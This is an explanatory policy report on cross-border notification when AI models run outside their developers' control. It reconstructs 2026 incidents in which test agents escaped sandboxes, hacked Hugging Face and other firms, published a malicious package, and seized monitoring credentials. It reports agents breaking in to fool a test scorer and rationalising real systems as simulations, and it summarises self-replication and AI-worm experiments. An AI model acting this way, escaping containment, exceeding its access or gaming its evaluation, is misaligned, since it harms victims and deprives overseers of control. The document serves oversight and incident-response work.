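# Notifying other countries when an AI model runs outside its developer's control

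## What it means for a model to run outside its developer's control

An AI model can end up running, or acting, on computers that its developer does not control, and those computers may be in another country. This can happen when a thief copies the model, an employee leaks it, or an AI agent leaves the environment where its developer was testing it. The other country's government may not know about the problem on its territory. Notification means sending a warning to an authority or another government, rather than making a public announcement.

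*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes a series of disclosures by leading developers, between May and September 2026, that their agents had gone beyond the limits their operators had approved. Some of those agents reached real companies outside their tests. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents.

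### Weights, agents and rented computers

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means loading those numbers onto suitable chips, feeding in text and calculating a response piece by piece. Nothing in an ordinary weights file restricts who can run it, so anyone with a complete copy and enough hardware can use the model without asking the developer, and can train it further to weaken the developer's safeguards.

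Finding the hardware to run a model is harder than storing a copy of its weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running it at a useful speed takes several specialised chips working together, usually in a data centre.

Without tools, a model only produces output. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions on computers by itself. The surrounding software reads the model's output, carries out the command it contains, such as opening a page or running a program, and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next command. Each command requires another round of inference on the machine that holds the weights, so the commands stop when inference stops. The commands may reach computers on the other side of the world while the weights stay where they are.

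Many organisations rent computers from cloud companies. These computers may be in a different country from both the customer and the cloud company's head office. The cloud company knows which account is billed and how heavily the computers are used, but it does not usually inspect what the customer runs on them.

### Five parties, four countries

Suppose a developer in country A trains a model, and a cloud company based in country B owns a data centre in country C. The model runs in that data centre without the developer's permission and breaks into the network of a hospital in country D.

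The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The cloud company is the host, whose computers run the model or agent. A host can also be a private person with a badly secured server. The hospital is the victim, an outside party whose systems or data the model has entered or harmed. Country A, whose law governs the developer, is the home state. Country C, where the computers are located, is the territorial state.

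B's courts can give orders to the cloud company, whose engineers can probably shut down a machine in C remotely. The hospital will call D's police. C has the power to send officers into the building, but it may be the last of the four governments to hear about the incident, since neither the developer nor the victim has any connection with C.

### Stolen or leaked weights

In the simplest case, a spy, a criminal or a disloyal employee copies the weights from the developer in A and runs them on machines in C. The developer cannot revoke the stolen copy, and switching off its own copy does not stop the stolen one. The host can stop the stolen copy by suspending the thief's account, and C's authorities can order the host to do so or seize the machines. If the thief owns the hardware, the thief is also the host, so only C's authorities can intervene. If the thief is C's own government, no outsider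 has an ordinary legal way to switch the model off, and warning C would reveal to the thief that the developer has noticed.

The developer is most likely to know about a theft first, because the theft takes place on its systems and involves moving a very large file. If it misses the theft, the first sign is an unusual customer at the cloud company or an intrusion at the hospital, and neither points to a stolen model. If the model is instead leaked onto a public file-sharing site, the developer, governments and everyone else can find out on the same day, and there may soon be too many copies, in too many countries, for any one authority to shut down.

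### A model that has copied itself

An agent that can access its own weights might copy them to an outside machine and start a second instance there. Researchers have produced this kind of self-replication in experiments. Once the copy is running in country C, only the host or C's government can shut it down. The developer can't, just as it couldn't if the weights had been stolen.

Unlike in a theft, there may be nobody behind the copy, so C's police may have no one to arrest. The copy may have rented its machines with someone else's payment details, or taken over a server without the owner's knowledge, in which case the owner is also a victim. It may also have copied itself elsewhere, so that shutting it down in C leaves another instance running in a fifth country.

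The developer again has the best chance of knowing first, and in this case it could know more than it would after a theft, because any record it kept of the original agent's actions may show where the weights went. If nobody reads that record, discovery depends on a host noticing an unpaid bill or unexplained load on a machine.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a rulebook for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), uses a single term for theft and self-copying, "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The term covers any transfer of weights out of secure storage, whether by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. Grouping the two makes sense when the question is who can switch the copy off. It is less helpful to the officials in C who receive the warning, because they will want to know whether a person is running the copy.

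### An escaped agent

An agent escapes when it reaches systems that its developer meant to keep it from, even if the model's weights do not move. In the example, the model keeps running on the developer's computers in A, while the agent finds a way out of its test environment, takes over a server in C and uses it to break into the hospital in D. The escapes of 2026 were of this type. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from internal environments and hacked into companies, including Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models.

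In this case, the developer can end inference, which stops the agent from issuing commands anywhere. The host in C can close the server, but the agent may find another machine to work from. Even after the developer stops the model, programs that the agent installed on other people's machines can keep running. The hospital therefore still has to clean up its systems, and the developer's records may be the only ones that show it what to look for.

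Either the developer or the victim may be first to know. If the developer logs the agent's actions, it has a full record of them but may not be reading it at the time. The victim sees an intruder but cannot tell that it is an AI agent or whose it is. The direction of the most urgent message depends on who knows first. After a theft or self-copying, A has to reach C, where the machines are. During an escape that the developer has not noticed, someone in D or C has to reach A.

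A single incident can move from one situation to another. If an escaped agent obtains its own weights and copies them outside the developer's systems, the developer can no longer end a problem that it could previously have ended in seconds.

### Published weights and distillation

Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download, after which they can no longer switch the model off or recall the file. People can use published models to do harm across borders, but the presence of such a model in C doesn't indicate that anything has gone wrong, and a government that sent a warning about each copy would be sending them constantly. If a company builds and runs an agent on published weights and the agent breaks into a hospital, that company is the one able to stop it, so for the purposes of a warning it takes the developer's place in the example.

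Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival in C might ask the developer's model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. The developer may have a grievance, perhaps a legal one, but its weights have not left A. The new model has different weights and runs under the control of the rival that trained it.

### Why "loss of control" makes a poor trigger

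Officials and researchers often discuss these events as "loss of control". The phrase is vague, which matters because a duty to notify might naturally be drafted around it. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date", and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that much of the literature never explains what control is.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) singles out two definitions of loss of control because both came from wide consultation among experts and policymakers. One is in the EU Code, which lists loss of control among four risks that developers who sign it must assess, and describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Signing is optional, and a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu,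 *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The other definition is in the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts. Its 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), describes systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

Stix and colleagues show the distance between the two with a real case. A coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The user plainly could not direct it reliably, so the Code's wording covers the case. Getting the agent back under control was easy, so the Report's wording does not. (They were working from the 2025 edition, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control" and left it unclear whether a very costly recovery would count. The newer wording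 settles that it does.)

In the case of the hospital in D, the Code's definition covers the escaped agent, since nobody directed it to break in, and the model that copied itself. Stolen weights are harder to fit, because a competent criminal can direct, modify and shut down the stolen copy. The definition covers them only if "humans" means the developer's own staff, and nearly all the causes the Code lists, among them misalignment, self-replication, deception and power-seeking, concern the model's behaviour. A developer that wanted to keep a theft quiet would therefore have a decent argument that no loss of control had occurred. The same wording is also far too broad. Stix and colleagues think it arguably covers a model that cheats on a test, which other countries don't need to be told about.

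The Report's definition misses more. It requires a model to be outside anyone's control, so it excludes stolen weights, which the thief controls. It also excludes an escaped agent that the developer can halt, and a self-made copy that the host could delete in an afternoon. It covers only a copy that nobody can get rid of, and by then the most useful moment for a warning has passed. A duty to notify based on this definition would also depend on how hard it will be to regain control, which nobody knows on the first day. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the definition because it is narrow, which is reasonable for planning against catastrophes, but early warning needs a broader one.

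*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses nearly the same test as the Report's 2025 edition and concludes that current AI capabilities are still insufficient for a loss of control. A duty to notify based on that reading would not have required a warning about any of the 2026 escapes. Bouke, by contrast, counts any publicly documented event in which an agent caused or attempted an effect outside the scope its operator had approved, even if someone could easily stop it. He found 22 such incident reports between January 2025 and September 2026, and in 20 of them the environment let the out-of-scope effect happen.

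Other definitions have problems too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control much as the Code does, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel, which the UN General Assembly set up, applied its analysis to the Hugging Face breach and warned that a local failure could spread across national borders. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject that framing and treat the breach as a failure of corporate oversight. They may well be right about who is to blame, but the hospital needs the warning either way, and a trigger that experts can dispute like this gives a developer or a government a reason to wait.

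Grading the events by severity does not solve the problem either. Stix and colleagues set the line between "deviation" and more serious losses of control at roughly $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US national risk assessment. A break-in at one hospital would fall far below that. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, which rise as misbehaviour by models becomes more common and harder to correct, so a single stolen copy that obeys its thief would not raise the warning level.

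Even the most concrete definition of loss of control can miss a stolen model. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a loss of control only when an agent takes an action that its operator did not authorise and that has an observable outside effect. This fits an escape well. But after a theft, the thief is the operator, so a model that attacks a hospital on the thief's orders has done nothing unauthorised.

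A duty to notify would work better if it depended on whether a model is running without its developer's consent or acting on computers without their owners' consent, and on whether any of the computers involved are abroad. These criteria cover stolen models, models that copy themselves and models that escape, and they can be applied without predicting how hard the model will be to stop.

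## Who found out and who was told in the escapes of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Both companies later published timelines, which show fairly exactly who knew what and when. Hugging Face noticed the break-in quickly but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI, which had the agents' records, did not know about the break-in. The companies did not discover that they were investigating the same incident until 20 July, nine days after agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

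Most of the times below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. They are in UTC, the international reference time.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before July

OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet since May. They worked in isolated environments, but many could fetch software packages through an internal server. On 26 May, some found a way through that server to the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with other agents on the server.

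That same day, other OpenAI agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used those users' accounts to create files and small web applications on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July break-in, which happened more than six weeks later. A duty to notify that depended on whether the owners had consented would have applied from that day if any of the computers were abroad.

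On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. The staff on call traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. They saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route into other parts of the network, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and on 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that develops the software. Security tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July the agents were on the internet again, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

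By then one team had seen the internet access, the on-call staff had seen the message board, and responders had seen a server takeover. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The first notification failure in this case was therefore inside the company, and no rule about warning other governments would have fixed it.

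### From the break-in to the alert

After 8 July, agents collected more exposed credentials and shared them on a new message board. They first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. By 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private code repositories. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, a figure from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to examine the events of 7 to 13 July.

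| Time (UTC) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and write to Hugging Face through users' exposed tokens | An OpenAI team sees some of the internet access |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's servers first disclose data | Apparently nobody |
| By about 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it | Hugging Face |
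| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | The public, and law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | Neither company knows of the link |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to activity on its own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and find the link | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | Everyone |
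| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a last checkpoint of the model family | OpenAI |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training.

The alert on 19 July came 11 days and 12 hours after the internet access on 8 July, and 8 days and 7 hours after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data. It came almost 54 days after the internet access in May.

Even these figures make OpenAI's detection look better than it was, because the alert that led to the discovery was about something else. It concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, which other agents were breaking into on 19 July. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The intrusion had ended six days earlier. Without the later activity, there would have been no alert, and OpenAI would have had to discover the intrusion some other way. Discovery took 8.3 days, but it could easily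 have taken much longer.

Hugging Face was faster. In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's staff and their AI tools with detecting and stopping the activity. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which ends at 14:14 on 13 July. If the agents' activity ended because Hugging Face stopped it, the company did so within two and a half days of the first disclosure of data, over a weekend.

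OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents after the alert. Responders began shutting down the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37 on 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of one of the underlying machines. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. Someone then found another checkpoint in light use, which OpenAI shut down on 29 July. If a government had asked during those six days whether the whole family was off, OpenAI could have given a wrong answer in good faith.

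### How the two companies matched their evidence

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, already identified the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system, which is more than most victims could be expected to work out. Commercial models had refused to process the attack logs, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff still did not know which model was driving the agents. The notice also contained no server names, account names or network addresses, so a developer that wondered whether its own agents were responsible had nothing specific to search for.

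OpenAI did read it, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. This was OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face about the intrusion, which OpenAI's own model had carried out.

The link emerged three days later, when OpenAI sent Hugging Face a routine warning. While following up the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's staff had found an account on an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping files. OpenAI has not named the service, which it calls "Organization 1". The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI told Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's internal package server.

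The shared credentials alone might have been a coincidence, since two attackers can steal the same password. Together with the server name and the storage account, they left little doubt. The server name pointed towards OpenAI and was in Hugging Face's evidence. There is no public information on when Hugging Face's staff found it or whether they could have recognised it sooner.

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same sequence, in which OpenAI learned of the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. A Reuters report carried in Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* differs slightly. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people told Reuters that the companies did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July. That fits OpenAI's version if the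 four were not counting the customer enquiry of 17 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its reporting had several inaccuracies but would not specify them.

### Other victims, and where the computers were

Hugging Face was the main victim but not the only one. The agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and worked from there. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed the customer's breach in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Modal's own platform was unharmed, and Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face amended its post to make that clear. The headlines named Modal, but for the purposes of a warning, Modal was a host and its customer was the victim.

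The storage account on Organization 1 belonged to a user whose credentials had been exposed online. OpenAI found no sign of harm to the service beyond the use of that account. In its 28 July update, OpenAI said the agents had used four accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident, and had only read from two of them. It said its models had also used "a few accounts" in other evaluations. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services. It did not say whether it would contact the account holders directly or rely on the services to tell them.

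The locations are harder to establish. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so the developer and the main victim were in the same country, but the servers may not have been. According to OpenAI's timeline, on 12 July agents took credentials from Hugging Face servers in four public cloud regions, which are groups of data centres in one area. OpenAI did not name the regions.

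If all four regions were in the United States, the agents may never have crossed a border at Hugging Face. If one was in another country, such as Ireland or Singapore, the agents ran commands on computers there, and that country's government had good reason to want to know. Hugging Face or its cloud providers could easily say where the regions were.

### Which authorities heard about it

By 16 July, Hugging Face had "reported this incident to law enforcement agencies". Its notice did not name the agencies, and press accounts differed. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, wrote that Hugging Face went to local police before it knew whose models were responsible. Reuters, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI got in touch. The FBI declined to comment.

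Both versions could be true, since the notice referred to "agencies" in the plural. On 2 August, a television interviewer asked Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, about the FBI. CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) records him replying only that the company had reported to "the authorities", and he described this as "kind of like a mandatory disclosure". He did not correct the interviewer, which slightly favours the FBI version, but neither version has a named source.

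Hugging Face reported the crime to the police or the FBI, though the recipient is less certain than the date. It made the report on or before 16 July, at least four days before it learned about OpenAI's role, so the report described an attack by an unknown party using an unknown model. Nothing in it suggested that a developer in San Francisco could switch the agents off.

None of these accounts mentions a report to a French, EU or other foreign authority, though one might expect a French or EU report because Hugging Face has French founders and users all over the world. It is unknown whether anyone made such a report, because companies often report to regulators without announcing it, and on 16 July Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

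OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions Hugging Face, JFrog, outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, but no government body. Booth wrote that the law did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident.

American officials later asked for information that nobody had sent them. CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'* lists a letter from state attorneys general to OpenAI and a request for a briefing connected with the House Committee on Homeland Security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the last week of August. The blog post of 21 July may well have been the first warning for a foreign government with no such powers over OpenAI.

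### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement served as a warning to its competitor Anthropic. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic began checking records of its own security tests to see whether its Claude models had done anything similar. It found signs of internet access and stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three break-ins at real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

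The agents in these cases did not have to break out. Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests, had supplied the environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left them connected to the internet. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access. The models were supposed to break into a fictional target, and ended up attacking real ones:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data.
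- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Over about an hour, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the agent then used to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

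Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so 12 to 16 weeks passed before anyone found it.

PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, as they would any malware, without anyone knowing about the agent. Weeks or months later, Anthropic told the PyPI team where the package had come from (the post doesn't date the incident more precisely). It is unclear whether the owners of the other 14 systems that installed the package were told. In July, Anthropic counted only the security company among its three affected organisations, though it later said that it had notified "all affected parties".

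Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in another environment built by the same outside company. Staff found it in August, six to eight months later, when a request for documents from outside investigators at METR led them to a set of tests they had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found no further case as serious, which makes a fifth case of this kind in its records unlikely.

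Anthropic's delays were far longer than OpenAI's, though the break-ins were smaller. The difference is due more to the victims than to the developers. Hugging Face's security team was watching and could publish what it saw, while the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not know they had been broken into. They might still not know without Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's announcement. In its July post, Anthropic does not mention telling any police force, regulator or government.

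### First accounts that later changed

Both developers went public within about a week of discovering what had happened, and both had to correct themselves. OpenAI first described one of the models as "pre-release", then said a week later that it was a research prototype never meant for release. The same update added the four outside accounts. OpenAI also said at first that the agents were after the test's answers. According to Forlini, METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents could already produce answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

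In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed.

The dates and the names of the organisations already identified held up much better than these explanations. A government receiving an early warning could reasonably act on what the agents had reached and treat the stated motive as provisional. It should also expect the list of victims to grow.

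### The other escapes

Less is public about the remaining cases, two of which Booth mentions. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an internal deployment of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access. Anthropic found out when a researcher received an email from the model. On 20 July, the day before its Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had shut down another internal deployment after the model got out of its sandbox. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

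The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported its own incident from testing Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic says it plans to examine those records too.

In the table, a dash marks a point that the accounts above leave open.

| Escape | Who noticed | How long it took | Who was told | Did it cross a border? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face; OpenAI found its own role later | At most about 2.5 days for Hugging Face; 8.3 days to OpenAI's alert | Hugging Face, JFrog, owners of other services, the public; Hugging Face told law enforcement | Unknown: American companies, four unnamed cloud regions |
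| Three Claude incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic, in a review of old records | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Irregular, the victims, PyPI, the public | Unknown: Anthropic did not name the victims |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | Six to eight months | Affected parties, the public | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5 under test at AISI | AISI reported it | – | Anthropic knows of it | American model, British government tester |
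| Mythos internal deployment, disclosed in April | An Anthropic researcher, from the model's email | – | The public | – |
| OpenAI internal deployment, disclosed on 20 July | OpenAI | – | The public | – |
| Meta's models | – | – | The public | – |

This list is probably incomplete. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company, and that OpenAI tries to patch escape routes as it finds them.

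Each of these accounts leaves open whether an agent broke into a computer in another country. The PyPI package is the most likely case, since anyone in the world could download it and 15 systems did so within an hour. In the AISI case, a British government body was running an American company's model, so a British official knew about the incident from the start. In the other cases, a foreign government would have had to learn of the escape from a company's website.

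## Detecting a model on someone else's machines

Hugging Face and OpenAI each held only part of the evidence about the July break-in. The evidence is similarly split when a model is stolen or copies itself, and the government of the country where the computers are located may have none of its own.

| Party | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who opened the weights file, data leaving its network, its own agents' recorded actions | A copy running elsewhere |
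| Host | Load on its chips, network traffic, the customer's account and payments | Which model is running, or whether the customer has a right to it |
| Victim | Traces of the intruder on its own systems | Whose model it is, and often that it is a model at all |
| Government | What its intelligence services collect and what companies report | Most activity on private computers |
| Outside researchers | Public posts, code and incident reports | Logs inside companies |

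The developer has the best evidence, but far too much of it for people to read, so they could easily miss a real escape. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

Software can look for a theft over the network by the size of the file. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights is a file of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

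| Speed | 1 TB | 119 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 26 hours |

The 119 GB column is for a mid-sized published model that researchers used in one of the experiments below. Real transfers take somewhat longer, because connections rarely run at full speed.

A fast copy is easy to notice but finishes quickly. An automatic limit on outgoing data could stop it, but an employee who reads the alert the next morning would be too late. A slow copy at 10 Mbit/s leaves more than a week to react, but it uses only about as much bandwidth as a couple of high-definition video streams, so it would barely stand out in a large company's network traffic.

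To catch the slow copy, the developer has to add up, over days or weeks, all the data that leaves the machines holding the weights. A copy sent at 10 Mbit/s adds 108 GB a day to that total. This should stand out if the machines otherwise send only text, since a million answers of 2 KB each come to 2 GB.

OpenAI's detection in July took 8.3 days. Detection that slow would catch the 10 Mbit/s copy when about 90% of the file had gone. Stopping the transfer then would still be worthwhile, because an incomplete copy normally won't run, but every faster transfer in the table would already have finished. OpenAI was not unusually slow. The median organisation takes 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

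Even when it works, monitoring a developer's outgoing traffic misses some ways of stealing a model's weights. An employee can carry them out of the building on a drive. Developers also send weights to cloud companies for legitimate reasons, and a thief who copies them from a cloud company's data centre doesn't use the developer's network.

When an agent acts remotely, no large file moves, because its commands and their results are mostly short text. If each of the roughly 17,000 events that Hugging Face analysed had needed 10 kilobytes of traffic, the total would have been 170 megabytes. The developer therefore has to look at where an agent connects and what it does there. In a sealed test environment, a single outside connection is enough reason for an alarm. Outside connections are normal for an agent that customers use on the open internet, so the developer has to judge each one by its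 purpose.

### What the host and the victim can recognise

Air and colleagues list four signs that a copy of a model produces on a rented machine: large file transfers, unusual chip use, newly started software for running models, and network scanning. Lawful AI companies produce all of these every day except network scanning.

The size of the bill is not much help in detecting a model either. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a machine that can run their smaller models at $1–2 an hour, or under $1,500 a month. *Signals in the Noise* estimates that a very active agent using a commercial model would incur about $75 in charges a day. A cloud company has little reason to investigate either sum if somebody pays it. A stolen payment card or disputed charges are a better clue.

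The victim sees logins, changed files and copied data, as in any break-in. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* thought two signs could point to an agent: doing far more than the task requires, and applying great skill to a trivial goal. The July escape fits the second sign well, since the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to fool a test's scorer. But the company could not have known that goal from its own logs, so a victim may have to rely on the first sign, which a thorough human attacker also shows.

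### Experiments with models that copy themselves

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reported more than 1,000 runs in which an agent tried to break into another machine and install a working model there. The researchers put the agent on one machine and a deliberately insecure web application on another. They told the agent to break into the second machine, copy over a model and the software that turns it into an agent, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

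| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Runs it refused | Success in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
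| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Qwen is a family of models with published weights. The Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own, which stay on the developers' computers. Their results therefore show skill at breaking in and installing a model, but not that a leading model can take its own weights out of its developer's systems. The percentages also leave out refusals, and counting those as failures would lower Qwen3.5-122B's rate from 19% to 7%.

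In another test, the researchers rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the Canadian one. The agent broke into the American machine and started a copy there. That copy did the same in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same in India. No human intervened, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per country. At that speed, the Finnish authorities would have had less than an hour before the copy there spread to India. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that, according to Palisade, crossing a border was as easy for the agent as moving within a region, while shutting the copies down would be a jurisdictional nightmare.

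The chain shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it would. With Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers measured three successive steps separately, starting each from a saved copy of an earlier success. Excluding refusals, the success rates were 19%, 9% and 6%. If those rates held in one continuous chain, about one attempt in a thousand would complete all three steps. An agent that could keep trying would succeed more often.

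The targets were also much easier to attack than most real ones. Each had a single simple weakness, no defensive software, and login details stored where the agent could find them. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and made sure the machine had powerful enough chips. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle, but they did not test that step.

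The models copied themselves on the researchers' instructions, not on their own initiative. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, although the success rate it measured had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents than about models spreading unprompted. Those priorities are reasonable, but officials in the territorial state would need a warning in either case.

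In some runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, so a developer or host watching for a large outgoing file would not have seen one.

In the second experiment, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026) tested how a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread through a whole network. They built it around a published model small enough to run on one graphics chip. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the weaknesses they exploit stops them. This worm used the model to work out an attack for each machine it found.

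The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated computers. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 of them and copied itself to 20.4, or 62%. Only 44% of break-in attempts succeeded, but the copies made repeated attempts. They could also use security advisories published after the model's training ended. On three extra machines with weaknesses described in such advisories, 41 of 67 attempts succeeded.

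Most of the simulated computers had no graphics chip, so the worm's copies on them sent requests to a model running elsewhere. In the main runs, that model ran on a shared pool of chips that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from a single machine.

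The 62% is not a forecast for a real company, because every computer in the test had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other, with no antivirus software or active firewall. The researchers also gave the worm no means of concealment, so it left regular traces that monitoring software could look for and that a criminal would probably try to hide.

Even in these conditions, the worm needed about five days to reach half the network. That is far slower than Palisade's 54 minutes per machine, probably because Palisade's agent always had one named target and the worm had to explore. Five days would be enough for a warning to help if somebody noticed the worm on the first or second day. Guan and colleagues expect such worms to spread faster as chips and models improve.

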